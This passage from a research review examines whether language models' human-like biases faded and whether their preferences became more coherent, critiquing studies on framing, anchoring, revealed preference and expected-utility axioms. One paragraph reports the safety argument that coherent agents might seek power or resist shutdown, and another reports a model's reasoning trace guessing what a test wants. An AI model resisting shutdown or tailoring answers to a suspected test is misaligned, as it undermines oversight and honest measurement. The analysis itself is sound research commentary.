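| Confirmation bias (discounting evidence against a past judgment) | −0.139 | 0 of 7 |
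| Framing | −0.336 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | −0.586 | 0 of 7 |

Only anchoring and framing differed reliably from zero after Kraishan corrected for testing six biases. The framing vignettes resemble the question about a medicine that helped 70 of 100 patients, not the choice between two disease programs. In each vignette, the model reads a percentage worded positively or negatively, such as 90 percent of deliveries on time or 10 percent late, and then gives a rating. People tend to rate the positive version higher, but by Kraishan's scores, all seven models rated it lower.

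Kraishan suggests that this may be overcorrection, in which training on human preferences first weakened the human biases and then pushed the models past neutral. That is possible, but Malberg and colleagues, who created the benchmark, got the opposite result with the same kind of vignette. They tested 20 earlier models and found an average framing score of 0.41 in the human direction.

The difference between the two formulas could explain this without any change in the models. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan does the reverse. If a model rates the positive version 5 out of 7 and the negative version 3, as a person might, the benchmark's formula with k = 1 gives (5 − 3)/5 = 0.40, and Kraishan's gives (3 − 5)/6 = −0.33. These values are very close to the averages the two studies report.

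Kraishan writes that the study applied k as the benchmark specifies and that positive scores always mean the human direction. Both can be true only if k suits the new order of subtraction. If Kraishan carried k over unchanged, the framing result is an ordinary human-like effect with the wrong sign. The anchoring scores could still have the right sign, because the benchmark's full formula can measure how far each answer is from a reference point such as the anchor. A rise toward a high anchor would then be positive under both formulas. Kraishan released the code and data, so other researchers can check this. Until they do, the reversals are weak evidence of overcorrection. A wrong sign would not affect the comparisons of size, because it does not change |s|.

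The loss aversion score has a separate problem, because a large |s| indicates a steady preference rather than sensitivity to something irrelevant. In the benchmark's test, a model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble with even odds of losing that amount or winning more than twice as much. The two versions swap the positions of the options, so a model that always prefers the same option picks opposite ends of the scale and gets a large score. If reasoning made a model's preference steadier, it would raise the average |s| and could hide a reduction in other biases.

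Kraishan suggests that a model that maximizes its average payoff would be expected to get negative scores. Whether it would depends on the amounts. If the choice is between a sure gain of 100 and an even chance of winning 250 or losing 100, the gamble is worth 75 on average, so such a model would take the sure 100. It would gamble only if the possible win were above 300.

Another study from late 2026 shows that human-like framing effects had not disappeared from every model. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choices resembled the disease problem, with 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares at risk, and the prompts described each topic both as gains and as losses. All six chose the safe option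 less often when the prompt described losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1 chose it every time for gains and 38 percent of the time for losses. By contrast, Chen and colleagues had found no such shift in GPT-4 on the original disease problem.

Before choosing, the models could also read short cards with more information about the options. With two cards, the framing gap shrank in every model, but with four, GPT-4o-mini showed a larger gap than it did with none. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so the models may have become more cautious without becoming less sensitive to how the options were described.

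### How overcorrection can look like disappearance

Even if Kraishan's signs are wrong, overcorrection would be a problem for some tests. Suppose three models all choose option 5 without an anchor. After a high anchor, the first moves to 7, the second stays at 5 and the third drops to 3. A test that counts only shifts toward the anchor would classify only the first model as biased, even though the anchor affects the third model's answer just as much. If these were a developer's successive models, the test would show the bias disappearing after the first model and not returning, even though the third model had it in reverse.

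GPT-4 showed a pattern like overcorrection in the experiments that the Wharton School summarized, where its estimates moved away from the anchor. But overcorrection cannot explain GPT-4's success on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), because Hagendorff and colleagues counted correct answers separately from non-intuitive errors. A model that overcorrected on the bat-and-ball problem would make one of those errors. The risk of mistaking overcorrection for a lack of bias is greatest for framing and anchoring, where researchers often have no correct answer to check against.

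### Forty-five models and eight biases

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for reasoning models. Counting only human-like errors matters in this study, which tested 45 models on eight biases and collected almost 2.9 million responses. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios, which a program filled with varying details and presented with five levels of background information. Between 17.8 and 57.3 percent of answers fitted a human bias, depending on the model.

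The resistance score is the share of answers that did not show the bias, so an unrelated answer counts as resistance, as would an estimate that moved away from an anchor. The table compares reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developer or of about the same size and family.

| Model | Resistance to framing | Resistance to anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.2% | 72.3% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 81.8% | 77.6% |
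| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (reasoning) | 86.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (reasoning) | 70.5% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0% | 78.6% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 94.1% | 72.1% |

The reasoning models resisted framing much better in every group, but their resistance to anchoring differed little, if at all. Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps against framing in a way that it does not help against other biases. That is mostly fair, although QwQ also did 19 points better than Qwen2.5 on representativeness (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype), close to its 22-point lead on framing.

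The framing questions may simply favor models that calculate. In one example, a patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon succeeds 89 percent of the time and is the better choice. Unlike the disease problem, this question has a correct answer. A model could learn to convert percentages and still choose differently when a prompt describes deaths instead of lives saved.

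QwQ and Qwen2.5 differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, and the researchers did not switch reasoning on and off within one model. Their results show that reasoning models resisted one kind of framing better, but not that longer reasoning was the cause.

### When the average payoffs are equal

Framing effects were still common in reasoning models when calculation could not show which option was best. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models scenarios with three options of increasing risk: a certain gain of 0.5 points, an even chance of 1 point, and a 25 percent chance of 2 points. All three are worth 0.5 points on average. Each scenario had two versions, one in which the model was in a position to gain something and one in which it was trying to limit a loss.

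Payne scored the three options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and subtracted the average for gains from the average for losses. Positive numbers therefore mean more risk-taking under losses, as prospect theory predicts. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and for Claude Sonnet 4 without and with extended reasoning:

| Scenario | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
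| Championship game | 1.64 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Business merger | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| Career change | −0.48 | −0.56 | −0.60 |
| Maritime crisis | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Border dispute | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Border dispute, in French | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Trade route dispute | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The best comparison is between the two versions of Claude, where reasoning made little difference. Payne's figures support the claim that military scenarios produced the human pattern more consistently than civilian ones. They give less support to Payne's statement that framing effects were far larger in the military scenarios, because the largest effect by a wide margin came from a civilian scenario, the championship game. The career scenario, also civilian, showed an effect in the opposite direction.

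Not all of these shifts are strictly framing effects, because the two versions often describe different situations. In the championship game, the team is tied in one version and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other. A coach who takes more risks when far behind is not being inconsistent. The scenarios show that reasoning models respond to a story with human-like risk preferences, which is weaker evidence of incoherence than a reversal on the disease problem.

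Payne also put the choices into mathematical notation for GPT-4o and o3. Both models then always answered that the options were equally good, for both gains and losses. But in its working, o3 assumed that value rises in proportion to points, which makes options with equal averages equally good. The models could also say they were indifferent, whereas in the stories they had to pick an option. According to Payne, o3 calculated the averages correctly in about 85 percent of its military answers, but because the averages were equal, it had to choose on some other basis.

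When the two options have different average payoffs, reasoning models look much more consistent. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models three pairs of options, first as gains and then as losses. One pair offered an 80 percent chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so a model that maximizes its average payoff would take the gamble when the amounts are gains and the sure option when they are losses. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro closely matched that model's, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For the ordinary chat models, the correlations were below 0.5.

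Ge and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are insensitive to framing, but they use an unusual measure that treats a model as consistent if it prefers one option for gains and the other for losses. Someone who takes the sure 3,500 gain and then gambles to avoid the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts, would also score as perfectly consistent. Turning a gain into a loss also changes the outcome as well as the description. The reasoning models' close match to a payoff maximizer is better evidence, because it shows that they did not switch toward risk when facing losses, as people usually do.

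Kraishan also tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and found no reliable benefit from reasoning. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Reasoning models do well on tasks they can solve by calculation, such as comparing gambles or converting a mortality rate. Calculation cannot settle a rating on a seven-point scale or a choice between options with equal averages, so the wording or the story can still influence the answer. A cleaner test would run Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios on a single model with its reasoning on and off.

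The studies by Kraishan and by Knipper and colleagues have similar findings on anchoring, although they score it differently. No formula gives the right share of a budget to allocate, and a model that does not know the population of Florida cannot work it out by reasoning for longer. Without a better number to replace the anchor, a model can remain influenced by it through several hundred tokens of reasoning.

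## Whether the shift was an early trend toward coherent preferences

GPT-4 solved puzzles that GPT-3 had failed, and later reasoning models chose between gambles with few of the preference reversals common in humans, at least when a calculation could settle the choice. The early experiments are weak evidence that these changes were the start of a trend toward coherent preferences. Later studies tested coherence directly, and they disagree about whether it grows with scale.

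### An inference that few people drew

Hagendorff and Fabi wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 "perform in a hyperrational manner". The phrase describes the models' answers to puzzles and trick questions, not their preferences. The published study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski concluded that progress in language models had "reduced our ability to anticipate their properties and behavior", as quoted in PsyPost's *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans*. Coherent preferences should make a model easier to anticipate, because its past choices would help predict its later ones.

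No one seems to have clearly argued that the errors disappeared because larger models have more coherent preferences. The closest example is a sentence in *Revealed Rationality* by Andrews (2026), an economist at MIT, who describes Hagendorff and colleagues as finding departures from "rational choice" that are smaller in later generations of models. This is a loose description of a study that used bat-and-ball puzzles and questions containing false assumptions, and Andrews draws no conclusion from it about scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that coherence grows with scale in *Utility Engineering*, but they do not cite the puzzle experiments.

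AI safety researchers had reasons to expect such a trend. For more than a decade, many had argued that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility will sometimes end up worse off by its own standards, as when circular preferences lead a person to make a series of losing trades. They argued that capable agents should avoid such losses and so come to act as expected-utility maximizers, which might seek power or resist shutdown to reach their goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid these losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which preferences expected utility can describe, not which agents lose out. One of their axioms, completeness, requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to value them exactly equally. An agent that cannot rank some options violates this axiom, but it can still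 avoid losses by never picking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether capable models become coherent.

### Right answers and consistent choices

Solving the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is weak evidence of coherent preferences. GPT-4 solved nearly all CRT problems, yet in the tests by Bini and colleagues it reversed its choice every time the prompt described the same final amounts as losses instead of gains. A model can also pass some consistency tests without having preferences by always picking the last option, as davinci did in the decoy tests.

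Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "coherence" and "rationality" for several different properties:

| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The right answer | The ball costs 10 cents |
| Invariance | The same choice however the prompt describes the options | A sure gain in one version, a gamble in the other |
| Transitivity | No circular preferences | A car over $3,000, $3,000 over a trip, the trip over the car |
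| Expected utility | Valuing a gamble by its outcomes and their probabilities | A sure 3,000, then a 20 percent chance of 4,000 |
| Repeatability | The same answer on every attempt | Option A once, option B the next time |

A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that gives the answer 10 cents every time is repeatable but always wrong. The CRT measures only accuracy, so its results could support a claim about the other properties only if those properties improved along with accuracy.

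### A budget of 100 points

The most direct evidence from 2023 comes from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, a standard task from experimental economics. The model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. Depending on the version of the task, the goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

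Suppose good A costs 1 point and good B costs 2, and the model spends 100 points on 20 of A and 40 of B. It could have bought 40 of A and 20 of B for only 80 points, so its choice reveals a preference for the first bundle. Then the prices swap, and the model buys 40 of A and 20 of B for 100 points. The first bundle would now have cost only 80, so this choice reveals the opposite preference. No stable utility function that always values more of a good can produce both purchases.

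The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. A theorem by Sydney Afriat shows that a set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. The score measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions go away. In the example, the rejected bundle costs 80 percent of the budget both times, so the score is 0.80. Purchases without contradictions score 1.

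Chen, Liu and colleagues ran each set of 25 decisions 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. They also varied the format for GPT-3.5. In one variation, the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point. In another, the model picked from 11 listed bundles instead of naming its own amounts. The table shows the average scores:

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, listed bundles |
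|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs contained no contradiction. Random choices cannot explain this, because 99.9 percent of simulated random shoppers contradicted themselves. But the model lost much of its consistency when the wording changed from "1 point buys 2 units" to "half a point buys 1 unit", which describes the same price. People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount.

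The researchers' estimates of the model's preferences suggest a reason. GPT-3.5 gave the two goods almost equal weight in all four settings (between 0.50 and 0.51), whereas people gave their own payment a weight of about 0.74 against a stranger's. The curvature of its utility was also close to one half in every setting. Dividing the points in proportion to how many units each point buys would produce almost exactly these numbers. If a point buys 2 units of A or 1 unit of B, for example, two thirds of the points go to A. Anyone who follows this rule maximizes √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of A and B, and so scores a perfect 1 whatever the goods are.

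Chen, Liu and colleagues do not propose this rule, and average estimates cannot prove that the model used it. But the rule would explain why the model treated such different goods alike and why it did worse when the prompt no longer stated how many units a point buys. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar formats led the model to fall back on common phrases such as an equal split. Under either explanation, the high scores reflect a consistent way of handling numbers in one format more than settled preferences about money or food.

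The study also tested only one model, so it cannot show a trend. Andrews adds that the test had only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that richer settings might be more demanding. With two goods, if no two choices contradict each other, there can be no longer cycles either, so the study could not test transitivity separately.

### Kayaks, asteroids and 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues cite that budget study as a hint of "deeper consistency", and looked for it in a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 chat models which of two events they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the two events in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

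They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Their model gives each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for example, a model should choose the better event about 76 percent of the time. If a single set of utilities can predict comparisons that the researchers left out when fitting it, the choices have a common order behind them.

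These predictions became steadily more accurate in larger models. Preference cycles became rarer, occurring in less than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples in the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

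This is decent evidence that the more capable chat models of 2023 and 2024 ranked events more consistently than weaker ones. It is less clear that size was the cause, because for several of these results the researchers ordered the models by their scores on the knowledge test MMLU, and the stronger models were often also newer and trained differently.

Part of the drop in cycles may also come from how the researchers measured them, as the probability of cycles in "sampled preferences". If a weak model always answers "A", averaging over both orders of the options makes each of its preferences 50/50. Preferences sampled at those odds form a cycle among three options a quarter of the time. The model would then seem to have conflicting values, even though its answers didn't depend on the options at all.

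One finding fits poorly with a general trend toward coherence. As models became more capable, their choices between money now and money later came closer to hyperbolic discounting, the human pattern in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose the value of a payment after t days is its amount divided by 1 + 0.2t. Then $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth about $92. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the order reverses, because the $100 is then worth $14.29 and the $110 is worth $15.28. Someone with these preferences plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes their mind when the day comes. This cannot happen under exponential discounting, in which value falls by a constant percentage per day.

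Mazeika and colleagues take the result to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future, and do not discuss the reversals. Their other tests would not detect the reversals, because a utility function can describe hyperbolic choices made on any one day. Bini and colleagues similarly found that several large models made more human-like choices about time.

### Always answering A

Soon after the paper came out, critics on social media pointed out that for some pairs, the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, a model might pick whichever was listed first. The critics suspected that the paper had measured this habit instead of preferences.

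Mazeika and colleagues replied in an added appendix that picking the same letter regardless of the order of the options is how models express indifference when a prompt does not allow them to say "neither". GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car in both when it was lowered to $1,000. Across many models, treating such answers as ties also made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better.

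The reply shows that the order of the options did not determine everything. The better predictions are weaker evidence of indifference, because averaging the two orders would also help if the habit were a bias that decided close calls. The car example also leaves open the possibility that the model could not rank the options. A model that valued the car and $3,000 exactly equally would take the money once someone added a dollar, whereas a model that could not rank them might still answer "A" at $3,001 or even $3,500. Increasing the sum to $10,000 cannot separate these cases, so smaller steps would have been more informative. The difference matters because only exact indifference satisfies completeness, the axiom at the center of Thornley's objection.

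### A ladder of happiness

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later changed the options in steps like these. In *Incoherent Values?*, they argue that one can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether preferences carry over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took 100 of the events from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most attractive. The slides that accompany the paper, MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, show the versions of an event about ten minutes of human happiness. The first is a faint flicker of contentment, the fourth is the original event (a human is happy), the sixth matches the happiest moment of the person's life, and the seventh exceeds it. The researchers compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives,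 20 times each, and reversed the order of the options in half of the trials.

One alternative was saving an alligator from death. A model should choose the happiness over saving the alligator at least as often when the happiness is more intense. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open model, failed this test twice. It chose happiness less often when the option changed from mild contentment to ordinary happiness, and again when it changed from the happiest moment of a life to something even better.

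Asked to compare two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so they recognized the intended order. But on average only 59.5 percent of the seven-step curves rose without a single drop. These are the percentages for some of the models:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
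| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | not available |

Model size does not predict these scores well. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning improved consistency in five of the six models tested with and without it, by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family but only slightly in Claude and Nemotron. It made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent.

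The test is stricter than the headline figure suggests. A drop is a preference cycle only if it crosses 50 percent, though MINT, the lab behind the study, presents any drop as one. If a model chooses one step over the alligator in 90 percent of trials and the next step in 75 percent, it prefers both to the alligator, so there is no cycle. A single small drop at any step also fails the whole curve. If drops were equally likely at each of the six steps and independent of one another, a drop at about one step in twelve would be enough to produce the average of 59.5 percent.

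The study therefore conflicts less with *Utility Engineering* than its title implies. The rate of cycles below 1 percent was measured on triples of random events, many as easy to rank as a kayak and an asteroid, while the ladders involve much finer differences. Ajavi and colleagues also found that on about 95 percent of ladders, a step's position helped predict choices held back for testing. The models' preferences seem to have a broad order, with many local failures.

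The ladder test can also be too lenient. A curve passes if it never falls, so a flat curve passes. A model that always answers "A" would produce one, because it would choose each step in exactly half of the trials. Comparing the steps with one another would expose that habit, but not in a model that defaults to "A" only when the choice is close. A flat curve can be reasonable, for instance if a model values an alligator's life above any ten minutes of happiness, but it still means that the model faced an easier test.

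Some of the apparent gain in coherence from reasoning may come from choices that respond less to the steps of the ladder. In all six models tested both ways, turning reasoning on reduced the share of comparisons with a statistically clear trend along the ladder, for example from 82.3 to 70.0 percent in GPT-5.4 Mini. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had notably flat curves on average. Reporting the results separately for curves that are not flat would settle whether flatness contributes to the gain. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage, although people reviewed them and another model checked them.

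The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10.1 percent. MINT calls this strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible personas, from which later training selects. But the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned to each answer. Two probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the slightest dip counts as a failure, whereas counts of 20 answers often tie. The base model's curves followed a steady trend about as closely as those of the tuned version, so much of the gap could come from the scoring. Itzhak and colleagues faced the same difficulty in comparing base and tuned models.

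### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Not everyone had expected capable systems to become more coherent. In 2023 the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite, that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behavior less and less well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested this idea with a measure based on repeated attempts at the same task. They split a model's error into two parts:

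error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging many attempts, and variance is the scatter among them. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, and all of it is bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which makes it 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

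The effect of scale depended on the experiment. In the Qwen3 family, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions from a knowledge test. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As those networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so their remaining errors became more incoherent.

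The pattern for longer reasoning was more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 all made more incoherent errors on questions that they reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, but longer attempts at the same question were still more incoherent than shorter ones. But raising the reasoning limit slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so a long attempt may be a sign that a model is struggling rather than the cause of its incoherence.

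Incoherence in this sense, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent. Because it describes errors on tasks that have targets, it does not measure preferences.

By this measure, a model that gives the tempting answer every time makes highly coherent errors. In the earlier experiments, text-davinci-003 mostly gave the tempting answers to the CRT problems, whereas ChatGPT-3.5, when wrong, more often gave some other answer. If those other answers varied between attempts at the same problem, the disappearance of human-like errors would count as a move away from coherence. Hagendorff and colleagues recorded only one answer to each problem, so their data cannot show whether the answers varied.

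### Four axioms, with and without reasoning

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested expected utility itself, using the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires:

- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and checked that the choice stayed the same.
- For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs among three options and looked for cycles.
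- For continuity, they offered $20 for sure or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in small steps. A model should switch from the sure amount to the gamble only once.
- For independence, they mixed the same third outcome into both options and checked that the preference survived.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that did not, across families and sizes. Many models that did not reason violated even basic requirements. These results support the finding by Ajavi and colleagues that reasoning usually helps, and they come from a test that is harder to pass with a flat pattern of answers.

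But two of the four tests, continuity and independence, come close to having right answers, because their prompts told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model with that goal should switch to the gamble when the chance of $30 passes 50 percent, because the gamble is then worth more than $20 on average. In the example for independence, both options pay $10 with a 33 percent chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20, so the first is better whatever the model's attitude to risk. Success on these questions shows that reasoning models can carry out a stated goal, but it doesn't show whether they have consistent goals without the instruction. These questions also don't test the certainty effect.

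If a model answers "A" whichever order the options appear in, the completeness test of Tak and colleagues counts a violation, whereas *Utility Engineering* counts indifference. Both choices are defensible, because only the prompts of Tak and colleagues offered "Indifferent" as an answer. The same habit can therefore lower a model's measured coherence in one study but not in the other.

One of the published reasoning traces suggests that some consistent answers come from guessing which reply the prompt calls for rather than from preferences, although a single example shows little about models in general. Qwen3-4B was given a choice between receiving $20 and receiving $30. Its chain of thought included the point that an AI cannot receive money, speculation about what the user was testing, and the conclusion that "Indifferent" was probably correct, but its final answer was the $30.

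The same model's preferences were also easy to change. Without special instructions, its choices between gambles and sure amounts closely followed the average payoff. When the prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more. Yet emotional prompts lowered its scores on the axioms only modestly. A model's choices can thus be fairly consistent within one prompt but change greatly under another, and a test that keeps the prompt fixed will not detect this change.

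### Models on both sides of the shift

None of these studies measured preferences both before and after the human-like errors disappeared. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo. Among OpenAI models, *Utility Engineering* tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but not GPT-3 or the original GPT-4. The closest evidence on how choices changed during the shift is still the comparison by Itzhak and colleagues, and its results are mixed. GPT-4 showed a weaker certainty effect than text-davinci-003 but a stronger decoy effect.

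The disappearance of the errors did not measure coherence, though coherence may have been increasing at the time. Later results support a narrower trend. Among chat models up to early 2025, stronger models ranked very different events more consistently than weaker models did. In 2026 the most capable models still had trouble with finer comparisons, and turning on reasoning usually made more difference than moving to a larger model in the same family.

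Researchers could still fill the gap with open models. BLOOM, which anyone can download, often gave the tempting answers to the CRT problems. They could run those problems, the 500 events and the ladders on BLOOM and a series of later open models to see whether accuracy and consistency improved together. They would need to include an option for indifference in the prompts and score base and tuned models in the same way.
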